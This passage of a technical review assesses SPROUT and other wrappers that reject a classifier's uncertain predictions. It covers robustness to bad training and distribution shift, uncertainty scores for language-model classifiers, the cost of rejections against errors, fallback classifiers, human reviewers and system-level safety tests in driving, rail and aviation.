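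The results can differ if the model is too simple. Suppose a classifier identifies failing hard disks from temperature alone. Of 1,000 disks, 100 are cold and all failing, 300 are warm and all healthy, and 600 are hot, with 360 of them failing. Let c = 0.25.

| Classifier | Disks labelled "failing" | Errors | Lowest penalty with a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dividing line, fewest errors | Hot | 340 | 175 |
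| One dividing line, chosen with the rejector | Cold | 360 | 150 |
| Two dividing lines, fewest errors | Cold and hot | 240 | 150 |

A classifier with one dividing line cannot label both the cold and the hot disks as failing. Ordinary training produces a line that labels the hot disks as failing, because this gives fewer errors. But the hot disks are so hard to classify that a wrapper will reject them anyway, and it must also reject the cold disks, because their labels are all wrong. Joint training places the line to label the cold disks correctly. No wrapper around the ordinary classifier can match this, because a wrapper cannot correct labels.

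The advantage disappears with two dividing lines. Joint training should therefore matter most for small models, such as those that must run on cheap hardware or that an inspector must read. Large neural networks are much more flexible, but they learn from limited data, so joint training could still help them learn the easier inputs better.

Evidence from large networks gives little support to the trained rejectors themselves. According to Xia and colleagues, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, a method that adds an extra output for "reject". For both, the network's highest class probability was a better basis for rejection than the output trained for that purpose. The success of the hybrid that discards SelectiveNet's selection head is consistent with this result.

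Joint training may still improve the classifier, so an owner who controls the training can train with rejection in mind and then add a wrapper, using whichever score works best on new labelled data. A buyer can only choose between suppliers and should compare their classifiers with the wrapper in place instead of choosing the one with the highest accuracy.

### Which measures suffer least from bad training

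How bad training affects a measure depends on which of the classifier's outputs the measure uses. UM2 and UM3 use the probabilities, UM5 to UM8 use only the predicted labels, and UM1, UM4 and UM9 use neither. The table shows the expected effects of four kinds of training fault, inferred from the measures' definitions.

| Fault in the classifier's training | UM2 and UM3 | UM5 to UM7 | UM8 | UM1, UM4 and UM9 |
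|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted probabilities but the same labels | Less reliable | No change | No change | No change |
| Too close a fit to the training data | Often overconfident | Useful if the checkers fit less closely | Can still expose errors | Same values |
| Too simple a model | May be confident about whole groups of errors | Useful if the checkers are more flexible | Misses errors that neighbours share | Same values |
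| Systematic labelling errors that the checkers also learn | Miss these errors | Miss these errors | Misses these errors | Mostly miss these errors |

The uncertainty measures UM1, UM4 and UM9 are the most stable, but not necessarily the most useful, since they have the same values for a good classifier as for a bad one. The checkers offer the best protection, provided they don't share the classifier's faults.

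SPROUT's version for labelled tables should be fairly robust to distorted probabilities, because UM2 and UM3 account for only 6.3% of the importance in its adjudicator, compared with 87.2% for the measures that use checkers. The image version is more exposed, since UM2 and UM3 account for 32.7%, and label smoothing is especially common in image classification.

Label smoothing can also affect the image version through its checkers, because UM5 and UM6 depend on how certain the checkers are. Even when the classifier is a black box, the user controls how the checkers are trained and can leave smoothing out.

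## Whether the wrapper works on new tasks and changed data

Khokhar and colleagues argue that a single SPROUT adjudicator could in principle serve every classification task, because it receives only uncertainty measures and not the input data. The adjudicator needs the same set of measures for every task, but Khokhar and colleagues also advise choosing measures to suit the type of data. A user who moves from tables to images can't do both, which is why the group had three adjudicators by 2026.

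### When the same values mean different risks

Let r_t(z) be the share of predictions with measure values z that are wrong in task t. A single adjudicator can make the best decision in every task only if r_t(z) is always on the same side of c, the penalty for a rejection. Nothing guarantees this. Suppose a classifier and a checker make independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong classes:

| Task | Classes | Classifier wrong | Checker wrong | Classifier wrong when they agree | Classifier wrong when they disagree |
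|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 20% | 0.7% | 55% |
| B | 2 | 20% | 20% | 5.9% | 50% |
| C | 2 | 20% | 40% | 14.3% | 27% |

Agreement is stronger evidence in task A than in task B because task A has nine wrong classes, so two wrong labels rarely match. With c = 0.05, the wrapper should pass predictions the checker agrees with in task A and reject them in task B. Disagreement is weaker evidence in task C because the checker is often wrong. An adjudicator trained on tasks like A, with a cut-off of 0.5, would reject every disagreement in task C, and 73% of those rejections would be needless.

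UM5 and UM6 reduce this problem because they also depend on how certain the checkers are. A weak checker with accurate probabilities gives values near 0, which the adjudicator can learn to discount. But some checkers are overconfident, and more so on some datasets than on others.

SPROUT's adjudicator doesn't receive the number of classes (2 to 10 in the labelled tables) or the accuracy of the checkers as inputs. Both would be easy to add, but with only 26 training datasets, the adjudicator might use them to recognise individual datasets instead of learning a general rule.

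### Results on held-out datasets

For classifiers of labelled tables, the residual error on the held-out datasets was below 10% in both 2023 and 2026. The image results varied much more across held-out datasets.

| Held-out dataset | Content | Classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | Nearly all errors caught, with few rejections |
| Food-101 | Photographs of dishes | 10 | AlexNet's error fell from 16.69% to 3.28% |
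| Flower | Photographs of flowers | 9 | Small reduction in errors |
| FER2013 | Faces showing emotions | 7 | Small reduction in errors |

On Food-101, the wrapper caught 80% of AlexNet's errors, so it must have rejected at least 13.4% of the predictions. Khokhar and colleagues don't explain the poor results on the other two datasets. Facial expressions are often ambiguous, so several networks may well predict the same wrong emotion, but that explanation seems less likely for flowers.

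The wrapper may have missed errors on flowers because the measures don't separate right from wrong predictions there, or because they separate them at values that the adjudicator learned to interpret differently. To find out, the group could train a new adjudicator on half of the Flower predictions and test it on the other half. If it caught many more errors, the problem would be the transfer between tasks. Otherwise, no adjudicator could help much, and the wrapper would need better measures.

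SPROUT at least halved the error rate of classifiers that learn without labels, but the residual error stayed well above zero on HAI Pressure, a dataset from the control system of a power plant. Khokhar and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers being less accurate and to their checkers also learning without labels. The second reason is more convincing. The first is weak because these classifiers were wrong less than 7% of the time, and SPROUT had caught every error of a logistic regression model that was wrong 22.63% of the time.

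The choice of training data may be another reason. In the selection the paper lists, the adjudicator was trained on six datasets about hard disks and one about trucks, then used to judge predictions about boilers and turbines.

### How new the held-out tasks were

For most of the labelled tables, the training pool contained similar datasets. When the group held out the network datasets SDN20 and UNSW-NB15, nine other network intrusion datasets remained. When it held out Fingerprint, nine other biometric datasets remained, and all ten have the same structure, with one normal class and four classes of simulated spoofing attack. The good results on tables are therefore evidence that the adjudicator works on a new dataset from a familiar field. They are weaker evidence that it works in a new field, such as medical records. A harder test would hold out all the network datasets at once.

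The classifiers were not new either, because the image adjudicator was trained and tested on the same six network designs, all pretrained on ImageNet and trained further with the same settings. Khokhar and colleagues expect their results to hold for other classifiers but do not claim that they do. Users with an unusual classifier would need to test the wrapper on it themselves.

The averages for classifiers that learn without labels also have a problem. The paper's chart shows averages over five adjudicators for Mechanical Failure and HAI Pressure. But the group held out only two datasets for each adjudicator, and a different pair each time, so at most one of the five can have had both Mechanical Failure and HAI Pressure held out. Either the averages cover fewer than five adjudicators, or the group tested some adjudicators on a dataset they had already learned from.

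### What happens when the data change later

In all these tests, the group fitted the measures on data from the new task. But data can also change after a wrapper goes into use. A difference between the data in use and the training data is called distribution shift. It includes new kinds of input (such as an unknown attack), gradual changes (such as a camera lens getting dirty), and changes in how common each class is.

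UM1 and UM9 are the only SPROUT measures meant to react to unfamiliar inputs. The others can all signal confidence in a wrong label, as UM2, UM3 and UM5 did for record C, the made-up example of a new attack. Even when UM1 and UM9 react, the adjudicator for labelled tables may pass the prediction because it relies on them so little.

Class probabilities can sometimes separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, however. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* took 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of their classes. When a CIFAR-10 picture was paired at random with a house number, the CIFAR-10 picture had the higher top probability 89% of the time. The figure was 85% when pictures from CIFAR-100 replaced the house numbers.

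When only the mix of classes changes, each input looks as familiar as before, and none of the nine measures reacts. Suppose attacks made up 1% of the training records, and a classifier correctly gives certain records a 3% chance of being an attack. If attacks then rise to 10% of all traffic, Bayes' rule puts the chance for the same records at 25%:

odds of attack = (0.03 / 0.97) × (0.10 / 0.90) / (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.34

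The classifier still labels them "normal" with a probability of 0.97. The same paper found a similar effect in networks that classify retinal scans. Many of their wrong predictions stayed the same when the researchers slightly altered the scans. This was partly because the mix of diseases differed between the official training and test data. Correcting for this difference removed about 40% of the gap between the networks' stability and their accuracy.

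### Unfamiliar inputs are not always misclassified

A wrapper should not reject everything unfamiliar, because a model may still handle it well. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that models that outline organs and tumours did well on some scans from different sources and failed on some scans from the same source as their training data, particularly those of kidney tumours and Covid patients.

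*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) found that a model's accuracy on its own dataset did not predict its accuracy on another dataset, and neither predicted how well it detected unknown kinds of ship. All the models did much worse on the other dataset of radar images, and some mostly returned the most common class. If a classifier and its checkers all mostly return that class, their predictions nearly always match, and UM5 and UM6 indicate confidence despite the failure.

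*A Canary in the Neural Mine* directly tested unfamiliarity scores as a way of finding prediction errors on drawings of familiar objects, unusually difficult photographs, and photographs altered by noise, blur or weather effects. The table shows how often a right prediction got a better score than a wrong one, averaged over 77 sets of changed images. Guessing would give 50%.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
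|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Distance to nearby training images | 49.4% | 52.5% | 68.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance to the classes | 42.3% | 80.7% | 77.6% |
| CANARY | 85.5% | 85.8% | 84.1% |

Both distances use the network's internal features, and the Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how widely those features vary. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the nearest-image distance did no better than guessing, and the Mahalanobis distance did worse.

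CANARY, the paper's own method, combines the highest probability with a measure of how unusual the image is compared with training images of the predicted class. It converts both to percentiles, s_m and s_r, and adds their logarithms:

score = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

The weight w was between 0.70 and 0.95, so the score depends mostly on the highest probability. CANARY matched or beat the highest probability alone on 379 of 385 combinations of network and changed images, and was never more than 0.02 percentage points worse. But the gains were small, and the method needs internal features that a black-box wrapper cannot access.

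It does suggest an improvement to UM1, which ignores the predicted class. Comparing an image with its predicted class helped every network on the most difficult photographs, while comparing it with all the training images helped less and worsened the results for ViT-B/16. A version of UM1 that used only the ranges of the predicted class could catch an input that fits the "attack" class perfectly but that the classifier labels "normal". Neither method can catch a misclassified input that looks typical of its predicted class.

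### How well error detection survives a shift

For the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, the highest class probability ranked a right prediction above a wrong one in 92.0% of pairs on unaltered pictures and 83.5% on pictures with 19 kinds of artificial damage. DOCTOR's score and entropy did almost the same on the damaged pictures, at 83.6% and 83.7%.

A fixed threshold performs worse than this drop in ranking suggests. On noisy pictures, the networks' average confidence was 38 percentage points higher than their accuracy, so a threshold set on clean pictures would let through far more errors than expected. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) states that models whose probabilities are accurate on one kind of data often give unreliable ones when the inputs change.

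Adding measures can help, but the benefit may not carry over to a different shift in the data. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* altered each picture in six mild ways, such as a small rotation or a slight blur, and recorded whether the network's label and confidence changed. A small trained model then combined these measures with the network's confidence, much as an adjudicator would. The table shows how much adding these measures changed the share of correctly ranked pairs.

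| Labelled data used to train the combination | Tested on | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | Noise | +13 |
| Other kinds of noise | Noise | +6.7 |
| Undamaged pictures only | Noise | +0.9 |
| All other types of damage | Noise | +0.2 |
| All other types of damage | Digital damage, such as compression | −1.2 |
| All other types of damage | Blur | −4.6 |

The combination was very useful for a kind of damage it had been trained on, and useless or harmful otherwise. SPROUT's adjudicator could have the same weakness, because it also learns from past examples how to interpret its measures. SPROUT's checkers might make it more robust, but the SPROUT papers do not test this.

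CANARY held up better, although its weight was chosen using only unchanged pictures. One likely reason is that its formula is fixed except for that weight, so it can't learn a complicated pattern that later stops being true.

An unfamiliarity measure also has a drawback when the data has not changed. *ShiftGuard* used only unshifted pictures and found that adding a distance score to confidence and entropy did not improve error detection. With 250 calibration pictures, the three-score combination could not guarantee an error rate below 5%. With 500 it could, but it passed far fewer predictions than the simpler scores.

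*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert and Kobelke, 2023) also compared confidence scores, on four biomedical tasks with many kinds of shift, and none of the scores reliably prevented undetected errors. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) mixed ordinary pictures with pictures of unknown classes. For most confidence scores, a stricter threshold did not steadily lower the error rate among the predictions that passed. Two confidence scores based on the gap between the classes' raw scores did better, as did one based on nearby training examples.

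Deliberately manipulated inputs are a separate danger, because an attacker may be able to mislead the classifier and the wrapper at the same time.

### Comparing whole batches of inputs

A change that is invisible in one input may be obvious in a thousand. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, in *SafeML*, describe a monitor that compares recent inputs with the training data. It works as follows:

1. During training, store the distribution of the features in each class.
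2. In operation, collect inputs in a buffer until there are enough to compare.
3. Measure the distance between the new distributions and the stored ones, and use it to estimate the classifier's accuracy without any correct labels.
4. Continue if the estimated accuracy is high enough. Otherwise, alert a person or switch to another system.

One of the distances, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the training records and the new ones. If 50% of the training records but only 20% of the new ones are below 500 bytes, the gap at 500 bytes is 0.30.

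The buffer has to be fairly large. With a large training set and no real change, a batch of n inputs still shows a gap of more than about 1.36/√n one time in twenty. This threshold is 0.14 for 100 inputs and 0.035 for 1,500. Rare new inputs are hard to find this way, because an attack that makes up 1% of traffic can widen the gap by at most 0.01, and distinguishing that from chance would take about 18,500 records. SafeML is therefore better suited to detecting broad changes than single odd records, which a wrapper like SPROUT has a chance of catching.

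Aslansefat and colleagues tested the method on small artificial datasets. On one where no straight line can separate the two classes, a linear classifier's lowest accuracy across ten test rounds was 51%, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate was 77%, so the method overestimated accuracy where a warning was most needed. For four other, more flexible classifiers, the estimates were 4 to 7 percentage points too low.

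Aslansefat and colleagues also tested the method on network attacks, but they split each day's records at random, so the two parts had nearly the same distribution. The test could not show how the method responds to changed traffic. They acknowledge that some classifiers tolerate some shift, so a large distance between the training data and new data does not always mean low accuracy.

A simpler way to monitor batches is to use the classifier's own probabilities. The user picks a confidence threshold on labelled data so that the share of predictions above it equals the classifier's accuracy on that data. The share of predictions above the same threshold in a new batch is then the estimated accuracy. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, these estimates were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points on damaged pictures, compared with 9.1 for averaging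 the probabilities. The method works on a black box that returns class probabilities.

Once a monitor has detected a shift, the owner can give more weight to past examples that resemble the new data, train the classifier further, or adjust it while it runs (*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*). The last two options require access to the classifier. The user of a black box can still reweight old examples or label some new ones, then reset the wrapper's threshold or retrain its adjudicator.

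### Language models used as classifiers

A language model can act as a classifier if the prompt asks it to choose from a fixed list of labels. SPROUT requires class probabilities, but many online interfaces to language models do not return them, as Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*. A wrapper can instead send the same prompt several times. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an uncertain model tends to give different answers.

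The exact match rate is the share of repeated answers that equal the original one. Suppose a model labels a customer's message "complaint". In ten repeats, it answers "complaint" seven times, "question" twice and "praise" once. The exact match rate is 0.7.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. For free text, another model first groups answers with the same meaning, but with fixed labels each label is its own group. Bouchard and Chauhan turn it into a confidence score, where m is the number of repeats and P_k is the share of all m + 1 answers in group k:

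confidence = 1 + ( Σ P_k log P_k ) / log(m + 1)

The eleven answers contain "complaint" eight times, "question" twice and "praise" once, so the score is 0.68. If the original answer had been "praise" and the repeats had given the other ten answers, the score would still be 0.68, but the exact match rate would be 0. A wrapper meant to check the original label should therefore not rely on semantic entropy alone.

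When the labels are fixed, the share of repeats that return a label also estimates the model's probability for that label. A user could calculate UM2 and UM3 from these shares, but ten repeats give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is 0.7, the estimate is typically off by about 14 percentage points. Because the repeats all come from one model, they cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time.

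#### Combining several scores

Bouchard and Chauhan found that the ranking of individual scores varied considerably between datasets. A weighted average of the scores, tuned on graded answers, usually outperformed each individual score.

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) tested trained combinations more thoroughly, using four models from 2024 and 2025 and nine datasets of mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, programming and long answers. Like SPROUT's adjudicator, each combination takes several uncertainty scores and predicts whether an answer, or one claim in a long answer, is wrong, although these are not classification tasks.

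The best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, but the gains were often small. In programming, for example, the share of correctly ranked pairs rose by one or two percentage points, from 87% to 89% for one model. The comparison used the single score that did best on the test data, which a user could not know in advance. But it also used the best of four ways of combining the scores, which favours the combinations.

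The lack of token probabilities made little difference. Combinations that used only the text of repeated answers did nearly as well as those that used every score, but they require the model to generate ten extra answers for each question. Combinations based only on the probabilities of a single answer helped little.

Chauhan and colleagues also trained combinations on one dataset and applied them to another in the same field, such as from one set of mathematics problems to another. The combination still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases. In 13 cases it did as well as one trained on the new dataset, and the largest loss was 3 percentage points. This is better evidence for transfer than the tests on damaged pictures, but the language model and the field stayed the same for each combination, whereas SPROUT's adjudicator has to work across both classifiers and tasks.

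Training a combination for each task may not require much data, since as few as 100 labelled answers were enough for some gains. Logistic regression offered the best balance of accuracy and stability. A SPROUT user who has labelled a few hundred predictions to test the wrapper could train a simple adjudicator on half of them and compare it with the ready-made one on the other half. But if the classifier is wrong only 2% of the time, 100 predictions contain about two errors, and the ready-made adjudicator may be the only practical choice.

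## Whether rejecting predictions makes a system safer

When a wrapper rejects a wrong prediction, the system gets no label instead of a wrong one. This prevents harm only if the rest of the system can respond safely and in time. Khokhar and colleagues acknowledge that handling rejections is not trivial and that the right response differs from system to system. Their experiments count errors and rejections on stored data and don't include any response to a rejection, such as a vehicle braking or a person taking over.

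### Responses on the road, on rails and in the air

A car can usually still read a traffic sign if the wrapper rejects some of its images, because it photographs the same sign many times. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, can read a sign from 50 metres away and has to start braking 30 metres before it. It has 20 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to read the sign, and at ten images per second it gets 14 images. If the wrapper rejects each image independently with a probability of 30%, it rejects all 14 about once in 20 million approaches. But dirt on the lens can spoil all 14, and the car then needs another source of information, such as a map and its satellite position, or a driver who can take over.

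A pedestrian detector leaves less time to respond, so rejecting a prediction would probably trigger emergency braking. Braking is better than hitting someone, but needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.

Rejection is best suited to railways, because a train can stop when a component gives no output for many cycles. Waiting for several rejections in a row filters out false alarms but catches fewer wrong predictions. If a wrapper rejects 5% of right predictions and 80% of wrong ones, independently each time, it will reject three in a row about 0.01% of the time when the predictions are right, but only 51% of the time when they are wrong.

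*AutoAgent0* (2026), which presents a safety system for automated driving, gives an example of this problem. An uncertainty monitor could intervene only after warning in three consecutive updates. The warning did not last that long, and the simulated car hit a pedestrian. The example comes from a paper on a competing system, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often.

An aircraft cannot stop in flight when the wrapper rejects a prediction, so its designers need an independent source for the same information or a manoeuvre that does not depend on it.

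### When a rejection does more harm than an error

The Florence group's 2025 study of fail-controlled classifiers, which can reject their own predictions, provides figures for weighing errors against rejections. Zoppi and colleagues took a random forest that detects network attacks in the CICIDS18 dataset and added a wrapper combining a probability threshold with an input detector made of extra trees, a variant of the random forest. For every 1,000 predictions, the wrapper rejected 223, of which 98 were wrong, reducing errors from 123 to 25.

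Suppose each error that gets through costs 100 units:

| Cost of one rejection | Total cost without wrapper | Total cost with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,300 | 4,730 |
| 30 | 12,300 | 9,190 |
| 60 | 12,300 | 15,880 |

With a rejection precision of 44%, the wrapper breaks even when a rejection does about 44 units of harm. It is well worth having if a rejection sends the record to a quick automatic check, but it may do more harm than good if a rejection cuts off a hospital's connection to its patient records.

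The cost of a rejection often depends on whether the label was wrong. Let E be the cost of an error that gets through, r_m the cost of rejecting a wrong label and r_c the cost of rejecting a right one. Per prediction, the wrapper saves φ_m(E − r_m) and adds φ_c·r_c. Dividing both by the rejection rate φ, and writing P for the rejection precision, gives the condition for a net benefit:

P(E − r_m) > (1 − P)r_c

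P > r_c / (E − r_m + r_c)

For a pedestrian detector, E might be 100 and the harm from needless braking might be 20. If braking after a real error nearly always works, r_m might be 5, and the break-even precision is 20/115, or 17%. If the car brakes too late half the time, r_m might be 50, and the break-even precision rises to 29%. If it always brakes too late, r_m is 100 and the break-even precision is 100%, so no wrapper can help, however well it detects errors.

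Errors also differ in severity. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) points out that misreading a 30 km/h speed limit sign as 20 km/h is less dangerous than misreading a stop sign as a 30 km/h limit. Suppose a classifier makes 90 mild errors that each cause 1 unit of harm and 10 severe errors that each cause 50. A wrapper that catches 80 of the mild errors and none of the severe ones reduces errors by 80% but prevents only 14% of the harm.

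Break-even calculations do not carry over from one classifier to another. When Zoppi and colleagues used the extra-trees detector alone, it rejected the same 22.2% of CICIDS18 inputs for every classifier, because its decision depends only on the input. Of the rejected predictions, 44% were wrong for the random forest but only 7% for Naive Bayes. Naive Bayes was wrong on 26.9% of all inputs, so rejecting its predictions at random would have caught almost four times as many errors per rejection.

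### Other classifiers as the fallback

A system can respond to a rejection by passing the input to another classifier. Zoppi and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with classifiers that each had their own rejection method.

| Design | How it chooses a label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery blocks | Tries the classifiers in order and returns the first label that passes | On tables, about as many right answers as a random forest alone, with many errors turned into rejections |
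| Recovery blocks with a last resort | Does the same, but ends with a classifier that rejects little or nothing | Few or no rejections, but more errors get through |
| Voting | Returns a label only if enough classifiers agree | Fewest errors overall, but fewer right answers than a random forest on tables |
| Weighted voting | Gives more weight to classifiers with a low residual error | Fewer errors, but a clear loss of right answers |
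| Stacking | Trains a further classifier to choose the label from all the outputs | More right answers on tables, but a poor result on images |

Recovery blocks can save time, because the later classifiers run only when the earlier ones reject. Zoppi and colleagues recommend starting with classifiers that let few errors through, even if they reject a lot, and ending with ones that reject little. Putting fast classifiers early also helps.

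The order matters because later classifiers cannot change a label that an earlier one has accepted. The group's chain for tables started with a wrapped logistic regression model, which let errors through on 2.9% of inputs, averaged over the three datasets, so the whole chain has a residual error of at least 2.9%. Its last member, a decision tree with the extra-trees detector, had a residual error of 1.6% on its own and rejected 13.8% of inputs. The chain rejects an input only if all four members do, which happens for at most about 11% of inputs. Compared with that tree alone, the chain's rejection rate is a few percentage points lower, but its residual error is at least 1.3 points higher.

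#### Classifiers that reject together

The group chose the members by looking at how often two classifiers disagree, how often both let an error through (the double fault) and how often both reject (the double reject). A classifier is a poor fallback for another if their double reject is high, because it tends to reject the same inputs.

In the chain, the logistic regression model and the decision tree had about 14% of inputs in common among their rejections, nearly all the inputs that the tree rejected. This overlap was inevitable because both used the extra-trees detector. On images, the wrapped AlexNet rejected 44.9% of inputs and the wrapped VGG11 rejected 33.6%, with 30% rejected by both. VGG11 therefore rejected about two-thirds of the images that AlexNet rejected, compared with one-third if their rejections were independent.

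Weighting the votes could not have had much effect on tabular data, because any three of the five classifiers outweighed the other two. Each classifier's weight was 1 minus its residual error, and the weights ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. The differences between the two voting methods probably come from how they treat rejections or how much agreement they require.

#### When the fallback always answers

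Zoppi and colleagues also counted how often each design rejected inputs of kinds withheld from the classifiers' training data. On the three tabular datasets, voting rejected 83%, 82% and 100% of these inputs. The recovery blocks with a last resort rejected none, because the chain for tables ended with a decision tree whose top probability was always 1, which always passed the threshold. This kind of fallback can give a wrong label to an input that the system would otherwise have rejected.

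Stacking rejected none of the unfamiliar inputs either, although it labelled nearly everything in MetroPT correctly. The results for voting and stacking are too favourable if the input detectors learned from the withheld anomalies.

### The time a wrapper takes

SPROUT makes classification four to five times slower, which can affect safety. If an image classifier takes 20 milliseconds, the wrapped version takes about 100. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time instead of 0.3. If the computer handles one image at a time, it processes 10 images per second instead of 50, which leaves fewer chances to read a sign.

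Khokhar and colleagues name three measures as especially slow: UM8 and the versions of UM6 that use tree-based checkers or neural networks. The effect of dropping them probably differs a lot:

| Slow measure | Used for | Importance in the adjudicator | Likely effect of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UM8 | Tables with labels | 0.4% | Small |
| UM6 with tree-based checkers | Tables with labels | 12.8% | Moderate or small, because UM5 and UM7 also use trees |
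| UM6 with neural networks | Images | 47.9% | Possibly large, because only one checker remains |

Khokhar and colleagues suggest using only fast measures when time or computing power is short, and expect this to make the wrapper less effective. They did not test this, so the last column is inferred from the importance scores.

Running the checkers only when the classifier's highest probability is low would save time on most inputs, but it would skip confident errors, where the checkers are most useful. Running all the checkers at once on separate processors avoids this problem. The delay then depends mainly on the slowest measure, although the system needs more hardware and energy.

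### People as the fallback

A wrapper can also send rejected predictions to a person for detailed inspection, as Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues propose in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*. They argue that a misclassification detector is practical only if few of its flags are false alarms. Their system, SafetyCage, also helps the reviewer find out what went wrong, for example by showing similar handwritten digits that the classifier mislabelled in the same way.

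In this example, the classifier was right on 97% of 1,000 test images, and the detector flagged 2.61% of them. Johnsen and colleagues report a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.48. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high only if a detector does well on both right and wrong predictions. These three figures imply that about 14 of the 26 flagged images were misclassified and that the detector missed about 16 of the 30 errors. The reviewer has few images to check, but more than half of the errors are not among them.

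The review workload grows with the number of predictions. Suppose a network produces a million records a day and a wrapper rejects 22.3% of them, as in the CICIDS18 example. At 30 seconds per review, each day's rejections would take about 1,860 hours to review, which would require more than 230 people working eight-hour shifts. With a rejection rate of 1%, about ten people would be enough.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong on a share h of the cases they receive, the error rate of the whole system is

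ε_w + φh

With a residual error of 2.5% and a rejection rate of 22.3%, the total error is 3.6% if reviewers are wrong on 5% of the rejected cases and 7.0% if they are wrong on 20%. The total is lower than the classifier's own error rate exactly when the reviewers' error rate on rejected cases, h, is below the rejection precision, here 44%. Reviewers' accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to h because the rejected cases are likely to be harder than average. Reviewers who mostly see false alarms may also start to approve labels without looking closely.

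The workload can rise suddenly as well. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, added noise to photographs of runways. Even at the lowest of three noise levels, a monitor that checks image properties rejected 99.8% of them. A team sized for the average day could not cope if a camera fault affected every image.

### Tests in which an alarm changes what happens

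Guerin and colleagues offer a way to measure a monitor's effect on the whole system. Their method gives each prediction a safety score S and a mission score M, based on what happens afterwards. A collision lowers S, and standing still lowers M. Averaged over the test cases, the three measures are:

safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it

residual hazard = S with a perfect classifier − S with the monitor

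availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

If every error is equally harmful and every needless rejection equally inconvenient, these reduce to φ_m, ε_w and φ_c. In a real system, they can be very different.

Guerin and colleagues showed this in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars and the car had to detect the person and brake. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one image to the next. They ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare, and scored the monitor in two ways.

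| | Scored by detection errors | Scored by accidents and driving time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Residual hazard | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Availability cost | 0.065 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of detection errors with little downside by that measure, but it prevented only about four of eight accidents and cut availability by 80%. One reason is that a single false alarm ended the drive. If a monitor raises false alarms independently on 2% of images, it has about a 1% chance of getting through 220 images without one.

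The simulation exaggerates the drawback of false alarms, because a real car could drive on after one. It also makes braking look safer than it is, because the simulated car stopped instantly. With so few accidents, the share that the monitor prevented is only a rough estimate.

A second experiment tested a monitor for drones that have to make an emergency landing. The monitor re-examined each possible landing zone at higher resolution and rejected those that seemed to contain a road or building. It removed about 80% of the hazard when judged as a detector of unsafe zones, but only a third when judged by where the drone would finally land. Rejecting a safe zone can be dangerous because, if no zone is left, the drone shuts off its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is.

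#### Combining monitors for landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested a combination of monitors on a network that finds the runway in photographs taken during landing. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The rejection precision in the last column can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Monitor | Errors rejected, share of all images | Right results rejected, share of all images | Rejection precision |
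|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's position and angle | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties, such as brightness | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

The combination caught almost half of the errors, but its precision was only slightly better than the 20% expected from random rejection. The only clearly selective monitor needs access to the network's internals, which a black-box wrapper doesn't have. The position monitor has another justification, since designers may want to reject images taken outside the intended approach path even when the network is right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical use. They tested single images, so the results don't show how many landings would have failed.

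#### Changing the response to an alarm

*RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots controlled by a model that processes camera images and instructions. With the same alarms, a scripted recovery movement reduced the excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4 compared with stopping and resetting the robot, so improving the response can matter as much as improving the detector. But in the two main test conditions, where the robots were already good at their tasks, no monitor had a demonstrably lower cost than never intervening.

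Such tests are still uncommon. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) evaluated driving monitors on recordings and states that this evaluation does not show whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applied Guerin and colleagues' three measures to another monitor for automated driving. Ferreira and colleagues' survey lists system-level tests in simulated driving, aircraft taxiing and drone landing. There appears to be no published field trial of SPROUT or any other wrapper that combines several uncertainty measures. Claims that such a wrapper makes a working system safer therefore rest on inference from stored data and on tests of other kinds of monitor.

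### What standards and the law ask for

Johnsen and colleagues summarise two requirements for high-risk systems in the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 15 requires resilience to errors within the system, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. A wrapper could help with both by containing some errors and showing people which predictions to check. But a wrapper that gives reviewers too many false alarms could make oversight less effective.

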